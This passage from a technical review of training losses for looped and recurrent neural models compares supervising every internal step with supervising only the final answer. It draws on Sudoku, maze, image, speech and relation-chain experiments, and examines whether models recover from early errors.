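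An undecided readout has low certainty when there are only two classes, but it can have high certainty when there are many. ImageNet, the image collection that Darlow and colleagues use, has 1,000 classes. Suppose an early readout splits nearly all the probability evenly between two wrong dog breeds. Its certainty is about 0.90, because the other 998 classes have almost no probability. A later readout that gives the correct breed a probability of 0.90 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes has a certainty of only 0.85. The CTM loss would therefore select the early readout and penalise it, although most people would call that readout hesitant.

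The architecture also affects how often early readouts are the most certain. In the ImageNet model, the learned decays are close to zero, so the synchronisation of two neurons is the sum of their products over t steps, divided by √t. If the product is the same at every step, the synchronisation grows in proportion to √t. It is then seven times as large at step 49 as at step 1, and the class scores grow with it. This makes the model much more certain without any new information about the image. With two classes, a lead of 0.5 in the scores gives a probability of 0.62, and a lead seven times as large gives 0.97.

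Hannagan's measurements suggest that this effect is large. In the one released model he studied, normalised entropy fell from 0.52 at the start to 0.05 at the last step, and the most certain step was typically the 39th of 50. When he rescaled the class scores to a common size at every step, the fall disappeared. He notes that nothing in the loss gives more weight to later steps. The accumulating readout has a similar effect, because it keeps early answers uncertain and the loss then skips most of them. The predicted class at step 4 differed from the final one for 38% of images, and this freedom to be wrong at first comes partly from the architecture as well as from the loss.

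A model can also use that freedom without exploring hypotheses. According to Sensorimotor AI, Darlow warned that CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, produces misleading behaviour because the model can "cheat" by assigning classes to particular steps. For example, a model with 50 steps could name the first class at step 1, the second at step 2 and so on, whatever the picture shows. One of its readouts would always be right, so the lowest-loss term would be close to zero for every picture. To satisfy the other term, the model would only have to be most certain at the step where it names the correct class. Its nine wrong answers would look like rejected hypotheses to an observer, but it would name the classes in the same order for every picture. The ImageNet model can't use this trick in full because a thousand classes don't fit into 50 steps.

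### Larger weights on later steps

A trainer can also keep a loss at every step but give later losses more weight. The table applies several sets of weights, each adding up to one, to the same three paths.

| Weights on steps 1 to 4 | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.57 | 1.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Each twice the one before | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
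| Last step only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.20 |

Any weights that increase from step to step give path A a lower total loss than path C, because the largest weights fall on A's smallest losses and C's largest ones. With equal weights, path B, where the model corrects a confident early error, has more than twice the total loss of path C, where the model loses a correct answer. But with weights rising from 0.1 to 0.4, B's total loss is lower than C's.

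The penalty for an early error shrinks as the weights get steeper, but it disappears only when the early weights reach zero. The difference between B and A, which is the extra loss from starting out confidently wrong, is 0.68 with equal weights, 0.27 with the second set and 0.18 with the third. Unlike the CTM loss, this penalty changes smoothly with the model's confidence, so a small drop in confidence never removes it suddenly.

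Decreasing weights, like the geometric series in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, have the opposite effect. If each weight is half the one before, the loss is 0.89 for path A and only 0.27 for path C. Such weights make sense for a model that should answer as soon as it can, but here they give the lower loss to the path that ends in the wrong answer.

Reducing the weight of the first readout from a quarter to a fifteenth leaves more room for early errors, but it also reduces the direct gradient at step 1 by the same factor. A trainer therefore has to trade a strong early gradient against tolerance of early errors. Palm and colleagues wanted losses at early steps partly to provide that gradient.

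### What happens at the unselected steps

Early steps that the CTM loss doesn't select can have wrong readouts without penalty, but they still receive a training signal through the hidden states, as early steps do under final-only supervision. Their computation therefore has to be useful to the step that the loss selects. In path A, both terms of the CTM loss fall on step 4, so its gradient is exactly the same as that of the final-only loss.

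In the CTM, the readout at step 4 contains products of activations from all four steps, so the gradient of its loss reaches the activations at step 1 directly as well as through the steps in between. Darlow said in a machine-transcribed interview, *I Invented the Transformer. Now I'm Replacing It* (2025), that synchronisation helps gradients propagate for this reason.

In path C, however, both terms fall on step 1. Gradients travel only backwards, so steps 2 to 4 contribute nothing to the update, and the model gets no signal from this example that it should have kept its answer. It may learn to do so from other examples in which a late step is selected, since all steps share their weights.

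In path B, each of the two selected steps has a weight of one half. The loss pushes up the first readout's score for the correct class with a strength of 0.49 and the last readout's with a strength of 0.025, so nearly all of the direct signal works to prevent the confident error at the start. The gradient also treats the choice of steps as fixed. It therefore doesn't account for the easiest way to reduce the loss, which is to make the first readout slightly less certain so that it is no longer selected.

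### Permitting revision and teaching it

None of these losses rewards a model for revising an answer. A fourth path that gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 at every step would have a loss of 0.05 under every objective in the tables, and path B never does better than that. Final-only supervision gives the same loss whether a model corrects an early error or never makes one, while the uniform average and the CTM loss are lower for a model that was right all along.

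It might seem better to reward improvement directly, by giving the model credit whenever its loss falls from one step to the next. Over the whole run, that credit adds up to

(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₃) + (ℓ₃ − ℓ₄) = ℓ₁ − ℓ₄.

Path B would receive a credit of 3.86, path A 1.15, and the path that was always right 0. Starting with the worst possible answer earns the most credit, so a model trained like this would learn to make errors in order to correct them.

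A loss can reward a model for reaching the right answer from whatever hidden state the earlier steps produced. Whether this teaches revision depends on which hidden states occur during training. If the early steps often produce a wrong answer and the loss then scores a later step, the later steps are trained to replace wrong answers. If the early steps are nearly always right or undecided, the later steps mostly learn to sharpen and confirm what the early steps produced. In that case, the model may be unable to abandon a wrong answer even though the loss leaves it completely free to, because it seldom had to during training.

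As training succeeds, a model can also run out of errors to practise correcting. In the same interview, Darlow recalled that a maze model backed out of wrong paths about halfway through training, before it became good at the task. The CTM loss also penalises confident early errors, which leaves the model fewer chances to practise undoing them. This may be worthwhile on familiar problems, where avoiding an error is better than correcting it. On unfamiliar problems, a model may make confident errors that it rarely made in training, and its lack of practice at undoing them could matter.

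Trainers can influence which states a model encounters in training without changing the loss. For example, Ren and Liu added partly solved Sudoku grids to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's training data, which gave the model practice keeping correct entries and filling in the rest. To give it practice correcting errors, a trainer would have to start some examples from a wrong answer and score the steps that follow.

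## Does supervising every step make final answers more accurate?

Losses on early readouts give early steps a more direct learning signal but also penalise early errors, so they could make the final answer more or less accurate. In most direct comparisons so far, they made it more accurate. The gains are usually small, and the largest come from experiments that also changed other things. A clean experiment changes only which readouts the loss covers and keeps the model, the number of internal steps and the number of weight updates the same.

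### All sixteen steps or only the last

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. Its model has 800,000 parameters and solves Sudoku by elimination, starting from a list of candidate digits for each cell. Each call to the model runs four transformer layers 16 times and then gives each remaining candidate a probability of being possible. The program deletes candidates whose probability falls below about 0.1. If this neither solves the puzzle nor exposes a contradiction, the program picks an undecided cell at random, fills in the digit that the model scores highest and calls the model again. It runs 64 of these searches in parallel on each puzzle and restarts any that reach a contradiction.

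The standard version averages the loss over all 16 internal steps. Every step within a call has the same target, which marks the digits of the correct solution that the current list still allows. The comparison version uses only the loss after step 16. Both versions use only the last step's readout to solve puzzles. Davis and colleagues trained each version three times, for 2,000 updates on the same 1,000 puzzles. They tested each run on 4,096 new puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles. The table's counts for each version cover all 12,288 evaluations from its three runs.

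| Steps with a loss | Puzzles solved | Batched calls per solved puzzle | Wrong answers | Puzzles left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 99.93% | 3.9 | 0 | 9 |
| Only the last | 99.72% | 6.2 | 16 | 18 |

The gap of 0.20 percentage points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.31) looks small because both versions solve nearly everything, but one version had 9 failures and the other had 34. The search outside the network also hides part of the difference, because a model that eliminates fewer candidates can compensate by guessing more often. The final-only version needed 59% more calls.

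The gain was consistent across runs. The reported spread implies exactly three failures in each run with all steps scored, and between 9 and 13 in each run with only the last step scored. The 16 wrong answers may be less evenly distributed across runs. In a related experiment that changed how the program chose its guesses during training, all 32 wrong answers came from one of the three runs.

The last readout is the only one that counts after training, and it became more accurate even though averaging gives it only a sixteenth of the weight in the loss. This may be because the steps share parameters, so the earlier losses also train the last step.

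A hard puzzle takes several calls of 16 steps each, and even the final-only version has a loss at the end of each call. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding losses on the other 15 steps. The comparison stops at 2,000 updates, half the length of the main training run. In another of the paper's tests, a model with a heavier weight on one part of the loss was 0.04 points ahead at 2,000 updates but slightly behind at 4,000. The extra losses may similarly speed up learning more than they improve the finished model.

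Other choices affected this model's accuracy far more. It solved 47.9% of the puzzles with one internal step instead of 16. It solved 24.0% when the loss left out the part that scores the digit in each settled cell, even though the rest of the loss still covered every step.

### Four passes in an image generator

*Looped Diffusion Transformer* (Chng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared losses in a text-to-image diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many rounds. In each round, the model runs six transformer blocks, then a group of five blocks four times with the same weights, then six more blocks that predict the clean image. To score an earlier pass through the group, the hidden state from that pass is sent through the last six blocks, and the result is compared with the same clean training image.

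The table gives average scores on four benchmarks that measure how well a picture matches its description. A model without the loop scored 55.2. The modified attention in the last column limits how much repeated passes overwrite the information already stored for each part of the image.

| Weights on passes 1 to 4 | Standard attention | Modified attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 56.2 | 58.5 |
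| 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 57.1 | – |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 | 57.5 | 59.1 |

Both sets of intermediate losses beat the final-only loss. The better set adds 1.3 points with standard attention but only 0.6 with modified attention, so intermediate losses and modified attention seem to fix partly the same problem. Modifying the attention helps more, adding 2.3 points without any intermediate losses.

The individual benchmarks are less consistent than the averages. With standard attention, the better loss raised the score on PRISM-Bench, a test of complex prompts, from 51.1 to 53.9 but left the score on DPG-Bench, a test of long descriptions, at 84.4. With modified attention, the DPG-Bench score rose from 84.2 to 85.3, while the PRISM-Bench score fell from 54.5 to 54.4. The choice between the two weightings also depends on PRISM-Bench alone, since the weights that double from pass to pass scored slightly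 higher on two of the other three tests. Each score averages three rounds of image generation, not three training runs, so differences of half a point could be due to chance in training.

Each extra readout runs six more blocks, which raises the training computation per image by 54%. Chng and colleagues matched this extra computation in a deeper model without a loop, but not in the looped model with a final-only loss. Longer training might have closed some of the gap for that looped model. In the deeper model, which has 32 separate blocks, the extra losses raised the average from 57.7 to 58.1, about a third of the gain in the looped model. This fits the idea that intermediate losses help more when the steps share weights.

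### Scoring only some of the steps

Kaloga and colleagues apply the loss to their speech recogniser only at steps 4, 8 and 12, so that the other steps don't have to act as complete recognisers. A loss at every step would penalise a step that did useful preparation but temporarily made the transcript worse.

Kaloga and colleagues varied the spacing of the losses in models trained on 100 hours of read English speech. Models with a loss at every step or only at the last step made more errors than models with moderately spaced losses. The exact spacing mattered little in a larger model with 16 internal steps. Its word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) was 8.39% with losses at steps 4, 8, 12 and 16, and 8.50% with losses at steps 8 and 16. When a separate language model helped to choose the words, the rates were 7.11% and 7.12%. They report one figure per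 setting, with no repeated runs.

The spacing experiment changes the model as well as the loss. At each step, the model receives a signal encoding its position between two checkpoints. This signal distinguishes four positions when the spacing is four, but it is constant when every step has a loss. This difference may account for part of the disadvantage of scoring every step. The unscored steps are also more constrained than the argument suggests, because the model feeds each step's predicted letters into the next step, so even unscored predictions have to be useful.

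The error rates between checkpoints give the argument some support. In a 16-step model trained on 100 hours of speech, the error rate fell from each checkpoint to the next, but not steadily from step to step. This would be expected if the unscored steps were doing preparatory work. However, the error rate fell more smoothly in a 12-step model trained on 960 hours.

A later loss can also affect earlier readouts. A model with losses at steps 4 and 8 had error rates of 14.22% and 12.07% at those steps. In a 12-step model with a third loss at step 12, the error rate at step 8 fell to 11.57%, so training for a later answer had improved an earlier one. But the error rate at step 4 rose to 15.20%, and in a 20-step model it reached 16.95%. The losses are averaged, so step 4 has half the total weight in the 8-step model and a fifth in the 20-step model. Final answers improved up to 20 steps, where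 the error rate was 11.02%, then worsened to 13.34% at 24 steps.

### Repeated supervision in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The largest reported gain comes from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which receives a loss and a weight update after every segment of internal steps. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract grid puzzles, analysed the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). According to the summary in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), accuracy rose from 19% with one supervised segment to 39% with repeated ones. An ordinary network that ran once per segment reached 35.7%, compared with 39.0% for the full model, so the model's two-level recurrence inside each segment added little.

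The rise from 19% to 39% combines the effects of extra losses and extra computation, because the model with one supervised segment runs only that segment, whereas the full model runs up to 16. To isolate the effect of the losses, an experiment would have to run all the segments and compute the loss only on the last. Without repeated segments, the model's 19% was close to the 21.0% that Wang and colleagues reported for a network of the same size that predicts the answer directly.

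Repeated segments could help by training better weights or by giving the trained model more steps on each test puzzle. Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026), in *Random Recursive Models*, measured the second effect in a related model that applies a randomly chosen layer from a small pool at each internal step. They trained a version with two layers on ARC-AGI-1, using 32 supervised segments of 15 steps each. At test time, it scored 47.4% with all 32 segments, only 1.6 points more than the 45.8% it scored with two.

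If repeated supervision improves this model's accuracy by roughly 20 points, most of that gain must come from training. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on only one or two segments, which would measure the gain directly. The image generator gives similar evidence. After training with four supervised passes, it beat the non-looped model even when it ran only one pass.

On Sudoku-Extreme, Mohamud and Ravanelli's model scored 87.2% with repeated supervision. Without it, the model memorised the 1,000 training puzzles and did poorly on new ones. This may be because each segment starts from a different hidden state, so the model is trained to improve many partial answers to the same puzzle and can't rely on a single memorised path to the solution.

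### Updates and truncated gradients

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's training program makes up to 16 weight updates in a row on the same puzzles, while a version with one supervised segment makes a single update before moving to other puzzles. The two versions therefore differ in how training divides its time between old and new examples, as well as in where the losses are applied.

More updates per puzzle do not always help. The model's learned stopping rule lets training move on to a new puzzle early, and on Sudoku-Extreme it used fewer than two segments per puzzle on average. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the stopping rule from the model's successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, performance on new puzzles dropped significantly. According to the paper, this was probably because training spent too long on the same examples. So a model that runs 16 segments on every test puzzle may still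 do best when it trains on only one or two for most puzzles.

The Tiny Recursive Model solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, compared with 55.0% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Both models use repeated supervision, as does every version in Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablation table, so these results can't show whether it improves accuracy. The table does show that the length of the gradient matters a lot. With the same supervision, the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy fell to 56.5% when its seven-update gradient was replaced with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's one-step gradient.

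That 31-point drop is larger than any gain from extra losses in the comparisons above. Researchers who change the loss and the truncation together may mistake an effect of the truncation for an effect of the loss.

### Targets that approach the answer

*Deep Improvement Supervision* (Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the repeated losses of the Tiny Recursive Model but gives each segment its own target grid. Each target has fewer wrong cells than the one before it, and the last target is the solution. For example, if the starting grid differs from the solution in 12 cells and the model runs six segments, each target might correct two more cells. The trainer doesn't need to know a procedure for solving the puzzle, because a program can generate the targets from the starting grid and the known answer.

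The method rests on a condition for when a segment improves a prediction. Let p(k) be the probability of answer k and Δ(k) the change that the segment makes to its score. A small move in the direction of these changes lowers the cross-entropy exactly when

Δ(correct) > Σₖ p(k) Δ(k),

so the correct answer's score has to rise by more than the probability-weighted average. Suppose that three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the third is correct. If a segment raises the first score by 2 and the third by 1, the average rise is 1.2. The loss then goes up, even though the correct answer's score has risen.

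According to Asadulaev and colleagues, a model trained only on the final answer has to learn which changes help from a sparse signal, whereas their targets enforce an improvement at every segment. But the targets guarantee progress only for the grid as a whole. If a cell still has the wrong value in the next target, the loss at that segment trains the model to keep the wrong value there.

The paper's main claim is that its method matches the quality of the Tiny Recursive Model with 18 times fewer forward passes and no stopping rule. A version with 0.8 million parameters scored 24% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 44.6% for the 7-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model, so this result doesn't show that the new targets raise accuracy. The method also uses a third as many supervised segments and an eighth as many internal steps, and its results reflect all of these changes together.

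### How well the comparisons isolate the loss

The table shows what else differed when researchers added intermediate losses.

| Comparison | Internal steps | Updates per visit to an example | Training computation | Training runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues: 16 losses or one | Same | Same | Nearly the same | 3 |
| Chng and colleagues: four losses or one | Same | Same | 54% more with four | No repeats reported |
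| Kaloga and colleagues: different spacings | Same | Same | Nearly the same | No repeats reported |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model: many segments or one | More with many | Up to 16, or one | More per visit with many | Not in Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary |

The Sudoku experiment by Davis and colleagues is the best controlled, and accuracy rose by only 0.20 points. In the comparison with the most additional changes, it rose by 20 points, from 19% to 39%. Those changes may have contributed to the larger gain, so it may not be the effect of the added losses alone. The difference between the two gains doesn't prove this, because the Sudoku model had less than 0.3 points left to improve.

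Differences in overall gradient size are a weaker objection. Davis and colleagues averaged the losses, so the weights summed to one and the last readout's weight fell to a sixteenth. Chng and colleagues kept the last readout at full weight, which raised the total to about two. Accuracy improved in both cases, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one way of scaling the losses. But neither group tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, so the models trained only on the final output may have done worse than they could have.

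### Mazes without intermediate losses

In one of Mohamud and Ravanelli's experiments, final-only supervision did well on Maze-Hard, a task in which the model has to mark a shortest path of at least 110 cells through a 30-by-30 maze. They trained their random-layer model with 16 internal steps and a loss on the last readout alone, and it scored 82.9%. The same weights scored 87.1% when they ran it for 24 steps. The published scores were 85.3% for the Tiny Recursive Model and 74.5% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which both use repeated supervision.

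These models differ in much more than their losses, so the result doesn't show that intermediate losses are useless on mazes. Mohamud and Ravanelli tried seven test-time depths with these weights and compared the 24-step result with the other models. The spread reported for that result comes from repeated evaluations of one trained model.

Small differences in the scores above are also hard to interpret. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the path in the dataset, but Davis and colleagues point out that a single maze can have millions of equally short paths. When they retrained the Tiny Recursive Model and accepted any shortest path, its best version scored 91.9%, compared with 84.5% under exact matching. A two-point difference between models could therefore reflect how often their correct paths match the dataset's.

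Still, on one task a model with a final-only loss did roughly as well as one with repeated supervision, while on Sudoku-Extreme the same kind of model generalised poorly without repeated supervision. Both tasks supply 1,000 training puzzles, so training set size alone can't explain why intermediate losses were necessary only on Sudoku-Extreme.

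## When a model starts wrong, does it recover?

A model can reach a high final accuracy without ever correcting a mistake if it has no clear answer until late in the run. Measuring accuracy after every internal step doesn't rule this out, because each figure combines gains and losses over many examples. Testing whether models correct errors requires tracking their answers to individual examples across steps.

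### Following a single answer

A change is wrong-to-right if the readout is wrong at one step and correct at the next, and right-to-wrong if the reverse happens. If pₜ is the share of examples with a correct readout at step t, then

pₜ − pₜ₋₁ = (share changing from wrong to right) − (share changing from right to wrong).

A rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% could mean that the model corrected its answers on 5% of the examples and spoiled none, or that it corrected 20% and changed 15% from right to wrong.

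A correction may also not last. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, followed looped transformers through long chains of operations and checked what happened after each model's first error. A brief hit is a correct readout after an error that is followed by another error. In a sustained recovery, every scored readout after the first correct one following the error is also correct. This test is strict, since a run that goes wrong, right, wrong, right, right fails it. However, a run passes automatically if its first correct readout after the error is the last one scored.

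An observer also has to know what the readout should have been at each step. Darlow and colleagues trained a version of the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) to add and subtract handwritten digits, keeping only the last digit of each result. In one example, the readouts are 2, 1, 9 and 1, and each is the correct result of the operations the model had received so far. An observer who compared every readout with the final answer, 1, would wrongly count the 2 and the 9 as errors and the 1 after each as a correction.

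### Changed answers in image classification

The CTM's image classifier produces 50 readouts for each picture, each an attempt at the same answer. Darlow and colleagues compared several ways of combining them. Averaging the class scores over the steps gave the lowest accuracy, so they suggested that the model may pass through wrong predictions of low certainty. The comparison shows that the early readouts are worse overall, but it can't separate the two kinds of change.

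Darlow and colleagues also show individual pictures as examples. On one, the model starts with low certainty and ends with the correct class. On another, it passes through the correct class and ends with a wrong one. They don't count how often either happens.

Hannagan's analysis of the released classifier allows a rough estimate of how often the model corrects a wrong answer. The predicted class still differed from the final one for 38% of images at step 4, 18% at step 8, 12% at step 16 and 8% at step 40. These figures include changes from one wrong class to another. However, the final answer is wrong for only about 28% of images. Even if all of those were among the 38% that changed after step 4, the model must have corrected a wrong step-4 answer for at least about 10% of images. This argument gives no minimum from step 8 onwards, because the share of images that change is then smaller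 than the 28% with a wrong final answer.

Many of these early errors seem to be answers the model has not finished computing, rather than wrong answers it settled on and later rejected. Hannagan froze the model's memory of earlier steps at a chosen point and applied the state update repeatedly. In 3,055 of 3,072 cases, the state settled at a fixed point. He then restarted the update 3,456 times, from random states and from states taken from other images, and it always reached the same fixed point. He found no second stable state that could hold the model at a different answer. In normal use, the memory changes at every step, so the fixed point moves and the state follows one step behind.

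The correct class is also detectable very early. On 50 of the 1,000 classes, a simple classifier that Hannagan trained on the fixed points identified the class with 82% accuracy at step 1. The CTM's own readout, restricted to the same classes, was 73% accurate at step 1 and about 92% accurate from step 13 onwards. The first states therefore contained more information about the class than the first readouts reflected.

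When Hannagan gave each image the attention queries from another image, accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 67.5%. The drop should have been larger if the model were testing hypotheses about each image, because where it looked would then depend heavily on that image.

The later states are still necessary. When Hannagan froze the state after step 4 and let the memory keep accumulating it, accuracy at the last step fell from 73% to 28%, while the model's confidence was even higher than usual. All these results come from one trained model and from images alone, so they may not apply to tasks that require a longer chain of reasoning.

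### Changed routes in mazes

Mazes should make revision easier to see, because the CTM outputs a complete route of up to 100 moves at each of its 75 steps. One could compare the routes and look for a wrong turn that later disappears.

Darlow and colleagues show the route at several steps for a few selected mazes, with the model's attention moving along the solution path. In one maze with a path longer than 100 moves, they ran the model for twice as many steps as in training, and its attention continued along the part of the path that it couldn't output. This suggests that the model learned a general way of following paths. The attention pattern isn't evidence of backtracking, and the researchers don't measure how often an initially wrong route becomes correct, either in the maze section or in its appendix. They also offer an interactive demonstration where people can try the model on individual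 mazes.

Counting changed moves wouldn't be enough to measure revision. If move 40 is wrong at step 10 and correct at step 60, the model may have taken a wrong branch and abandoned it, or it may not have worked out the route that far by step 10. The second explanation is plausible because the training curriculum scores the opening moves that the model already gets right plus five more, so the model learns routes from the start outwards. Better evidence would be a route that follows a dead end for several moves at one step and takes the correct branch at a later step.

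Darlow's recollection of a half-trained maze model backing out of wrong paths is not a measurement either.

### Sudden solutions in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Ren and Liu followed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model through individual Sudoku puzzles. The average loss over the test puzzles falls smoothly from segment to segment, which suggests that the model gradually improves its answer.

The loss on an individual puzzle usually drops quickly to a fairly low level, stays there for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches zero. The average is smooth because the sudden drops happen at different times for different puzzles. If 16 puzzles went from a loss of 1 to 0, one puzzle per segment, the average would fall by 1/16 per segment, though no puzzle improved gradually.

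To see what the hidden state does in the meantime, Ren and Liu projected each run onto the two directions in which its states varied most, and found four patterns.

| Path of the hidden state | Result |
|---|---|
| Reaches the correct fixed point within the first few segments | Solved early |
| Stays near one point for many segments, then leaps away in a new direction | Solved after a delay |
| Wanders or oscillates without settling | Not solved |
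| Settles on a fixed point that gives a wrong grid | Not solved |

The delayed solutions are clear cases of recovery, because the model outputs a wrong grid for many segments and then corrects it. Ren and Liu sorted the runs by eye and don't report how many fall into each group, so the rate of recovery is unknown.

For one puzzle with a delayed solution, the researchers started the model from many different points in the two-dimensional projection. It solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started near the correct fixed point, but when it started near the wrong one, it stayed there for a large and variable number of segments, sometimes for the whole run. A sharp boundary separated the two regions. The model therefore had no reliable way to get from a bad state to a good one.

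Ren and Liu suggest that a wrong fixed point is a grid with few visible conflicts. They count the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box:

E = Σᵤ Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1),

where u runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes and d over the nine digits. A row with two 5s and no 7 adds 1 to E. A valid completed grid has E = 0. Between the wrong fixed point and the correct one, E first rises slightly and then falls to zero. A procedure that accepted only changes that reduce the number of conflicts would get stuck at the wrong grid. Ren and Liu caution that it would be premature to say that the model runs such a procedure.

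They conclude that the model is "guessing" rather than reasoning, since most segments make no visible progress. The plateau alone is weak evidence for this, because a person reasoning through a Sudoku can also be stuck for a long time until one deduction lets them fill in the rest. The hidden states are better evidence. In a two-dimensional projection, they stay near one point during the plateau instead of moving steadily towards the solution, though the projection can miss progress in other directions.

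### Getting past a wrong fixed point

The most direct way to free a trapped model would be to push its hidden state away from the wrong fixed point. Ren and Liu tried this by adding random changes to the state. The model then solved a few puzzles it had failed before, but it usually became unstable, and they found no reliable method.

Ren and Liu had more success when they changed the puzzle or the weights. Sudoku's rules don't depend on which symbol stands for which digit, so a program can, for example, swap all the 3s and 7s, let the model solve the new puzzle, and then swap them back. The relabelled puzzle is a new input to the model, so its hidden state takes a different path. They used nine relabelled copies of each puzzle. Separately, they ran each puzzle through ten versions of the model, saved about every 1,000 updates during the second half of training. In both methods, they discarded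 runs that didn't stop within the step limit and took a majority vote among the rest.

The table gives accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, with and without the partly solved puzzles that Ren and Liu added to the training data.

| Runs for each test puzzle | Original training data | Partly solved puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Saved versions of the model | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled copies | 73.2% | 78.4% |
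| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Most of the improvement from 55.0% to 96.9% comes from trying each puzzle several times. Relabelling adds 18.2 points without changing the weights, so whether the model solves a puzzle often depends on an arbitrary choice of symbols. These methods give the model more chances to avoid a wrong fixed point, and the vote then selects among the answers, but they don't teach the model to leave a wrong fixed point during a run.

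Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data improves a single run by only 4.9 points, but it improves the vote over saved versions of the model by 15.1. It also fixes the failures on nearly finished grids. Those failures could include changing the given digits, because nothing in the architecture forces the model to preserve them.

When Ren and Liu repeated the analysis on Maze-Hard, the model nearly always found the path in the first few segments or not at all. Most failures came from instability rather than from settling on a wrong fixed point. Voting over saved versions of the model raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, while swapping the start and end of the maze raised it only to 76.7%.

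### Errors in a long chain

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model can sometimes recover after many segments with a wrong grid. Liang and colleagues found much less recovery in a looped transformer that had learned to follow a chain of relations. Each input gives a starting entity in a graph and a list of relations, and the model has to find the entity at the end. For example, a chain might lead from a person to their employer, then to the employer's home city, although the experiment used artificial entities and relations.

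The model applies its three transformer layers once per input item, counting the starting entity. Training scored only the final answer and used at most 11 relations. With inputs of that length, the model answered all 64 test walks correctly. It had learned to follow one relation per internal step, so Liang and colleagues could compare each readout with the entity the model should have reached by then.

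They then tested 64 new walks with 19 relations and another 64 with 29. The table shows what happened on the walks where the model made an error before the last intermediate result.

| | 19 relations | 29 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Walks tested | 64 | 64 |
| Walks with such an error | 21 | 64 |
| At least one correct intermediate result afterwards | 2 | 22 |
| Sustained recovery | 0 | 0 |
| Correct final answer after the error | 1 | 0 |

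With 29 relations, more than twice the longest training chain, the model later produced a correct intermediate result in 22 of the 64 walks, but it never stayed correct and got all 64 final answers wrong. With 19 relations, it got one final answer right without a sustained recovery. This was possible because the model runs one extra step after the last relation, which Liang and colleagues score separately.

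The 22 brief hits may have occurred by chance rather than through attempts at repair. After its first error, the model had about 21 intermediate results left on an average walk with 29 relations. If each had a 2% chance of being correct by accident, about 22 of the 64 walks would contain at least one hit. None of the 64 walks showed sustained recovery, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. Both figures come from a single trained model.

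Without recovery, small error rates build up. If hₖ is the chance of a first error at relation k, the chance that all K intermediate results are correct is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K).

Making the input longer made even the early steps less reliable. With 19 relations, 43 of the 64 walks had no error in the first 18 intermediate results, which implies an error rate of about 2.2% per relation. At that rate, more than half of the walks with 29 relations would have had no error in their first 28 results, but none did. Their first error came at about the eighth relation on average, well within the length the model had handled in training.

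Liang and colleagues traced much of this to the position from which the model reads its answer. They built pairs of inputs that began with the same 19 relations, and the longer input in each pair had ten more at the end. Midway through the longer run, they replaced the hidden state at the answer position with the matching state from the shorter run. Accuracy on the next entity, averaged over relations 12 to 19, rose from 5.5% to 83.6%, almost the same as in the shorter runs. The model could still carry out the next operation from a good state, but it couldn't restore that state itself.

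### Refining an answer and extending a chain

The four-hop walk from A to C shows why some errors are easier to repair than others. The arrows form the cycle A → D → B → E → C → A, so the correct path visits D, B, E and C. Suppose a model stores only its current node and moves one hop per step. If it goes from D to E by mistake, it stays one node ahead even though it follows the next two arrows correctly, to C and then A, and it answers A.

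A model at the wrong node can't return to the correct path by following the arrows, because no two nodes lead to the same place. The same is true of Liang and colleagues' graph, where applying one relation to two different entities always gives different results. An error can disappear by luck only in tasks where some operations send two different states to the same result.

Now suppose that a model stores the whole path and rechecks all of it at every step. It starts with the same wrong path, D, E, C, A. At each step, it replaces every node with the one that follows the preceding node in the old path, using A as the fixed start:

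1. D, E, C, A becomes D, B, C, A.
2. D, B, C, A becomes D, B, E, A.
3. D, B, E, A becomes D, B, E, C.

The arrows and the task are the same, but this model repairs the error in three steps. It can do this because it keeps the start, the arrows and a complete candidate path, and at every step it applies the same check to every part of that path. Once the path is correct, further steps don't change it.

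The Tiny Recursive Model has a similar structure. In the training code that Es'kin and Smorkalov print, it stores a candidate answer and a separate working state. It updates the working state six times, using the puzzle and the current candidate each time, and then revises the candidate. A wrong digit in one round therefore needn't carry over to the next, because the model can still compare it with the puzzle.

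A model can have access to its whole input and still fail to repair an error. Liang and colleagues' model receives the whole input again at every step, including the starting entity and all the relations, so it could in principle start over. But its learned procedure overwrites the current entity and moves on to the next relation, and the single extra step at the end is not enough to repeat a long chain.

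Keeping the earlier results isn't enough for recovery either. A second looped transformer in the study stores each intermediate entity at a separate position, like the stored path in the example. Liang and colleagues disturbed one of these positions during a single step by inserting its state from a later step. The average probability of the correct next entity then peaked at 0.040 over the remaining steps, compared with 0.777 without the disturbance. The model evidently did not recompute the damaged part of the chain.

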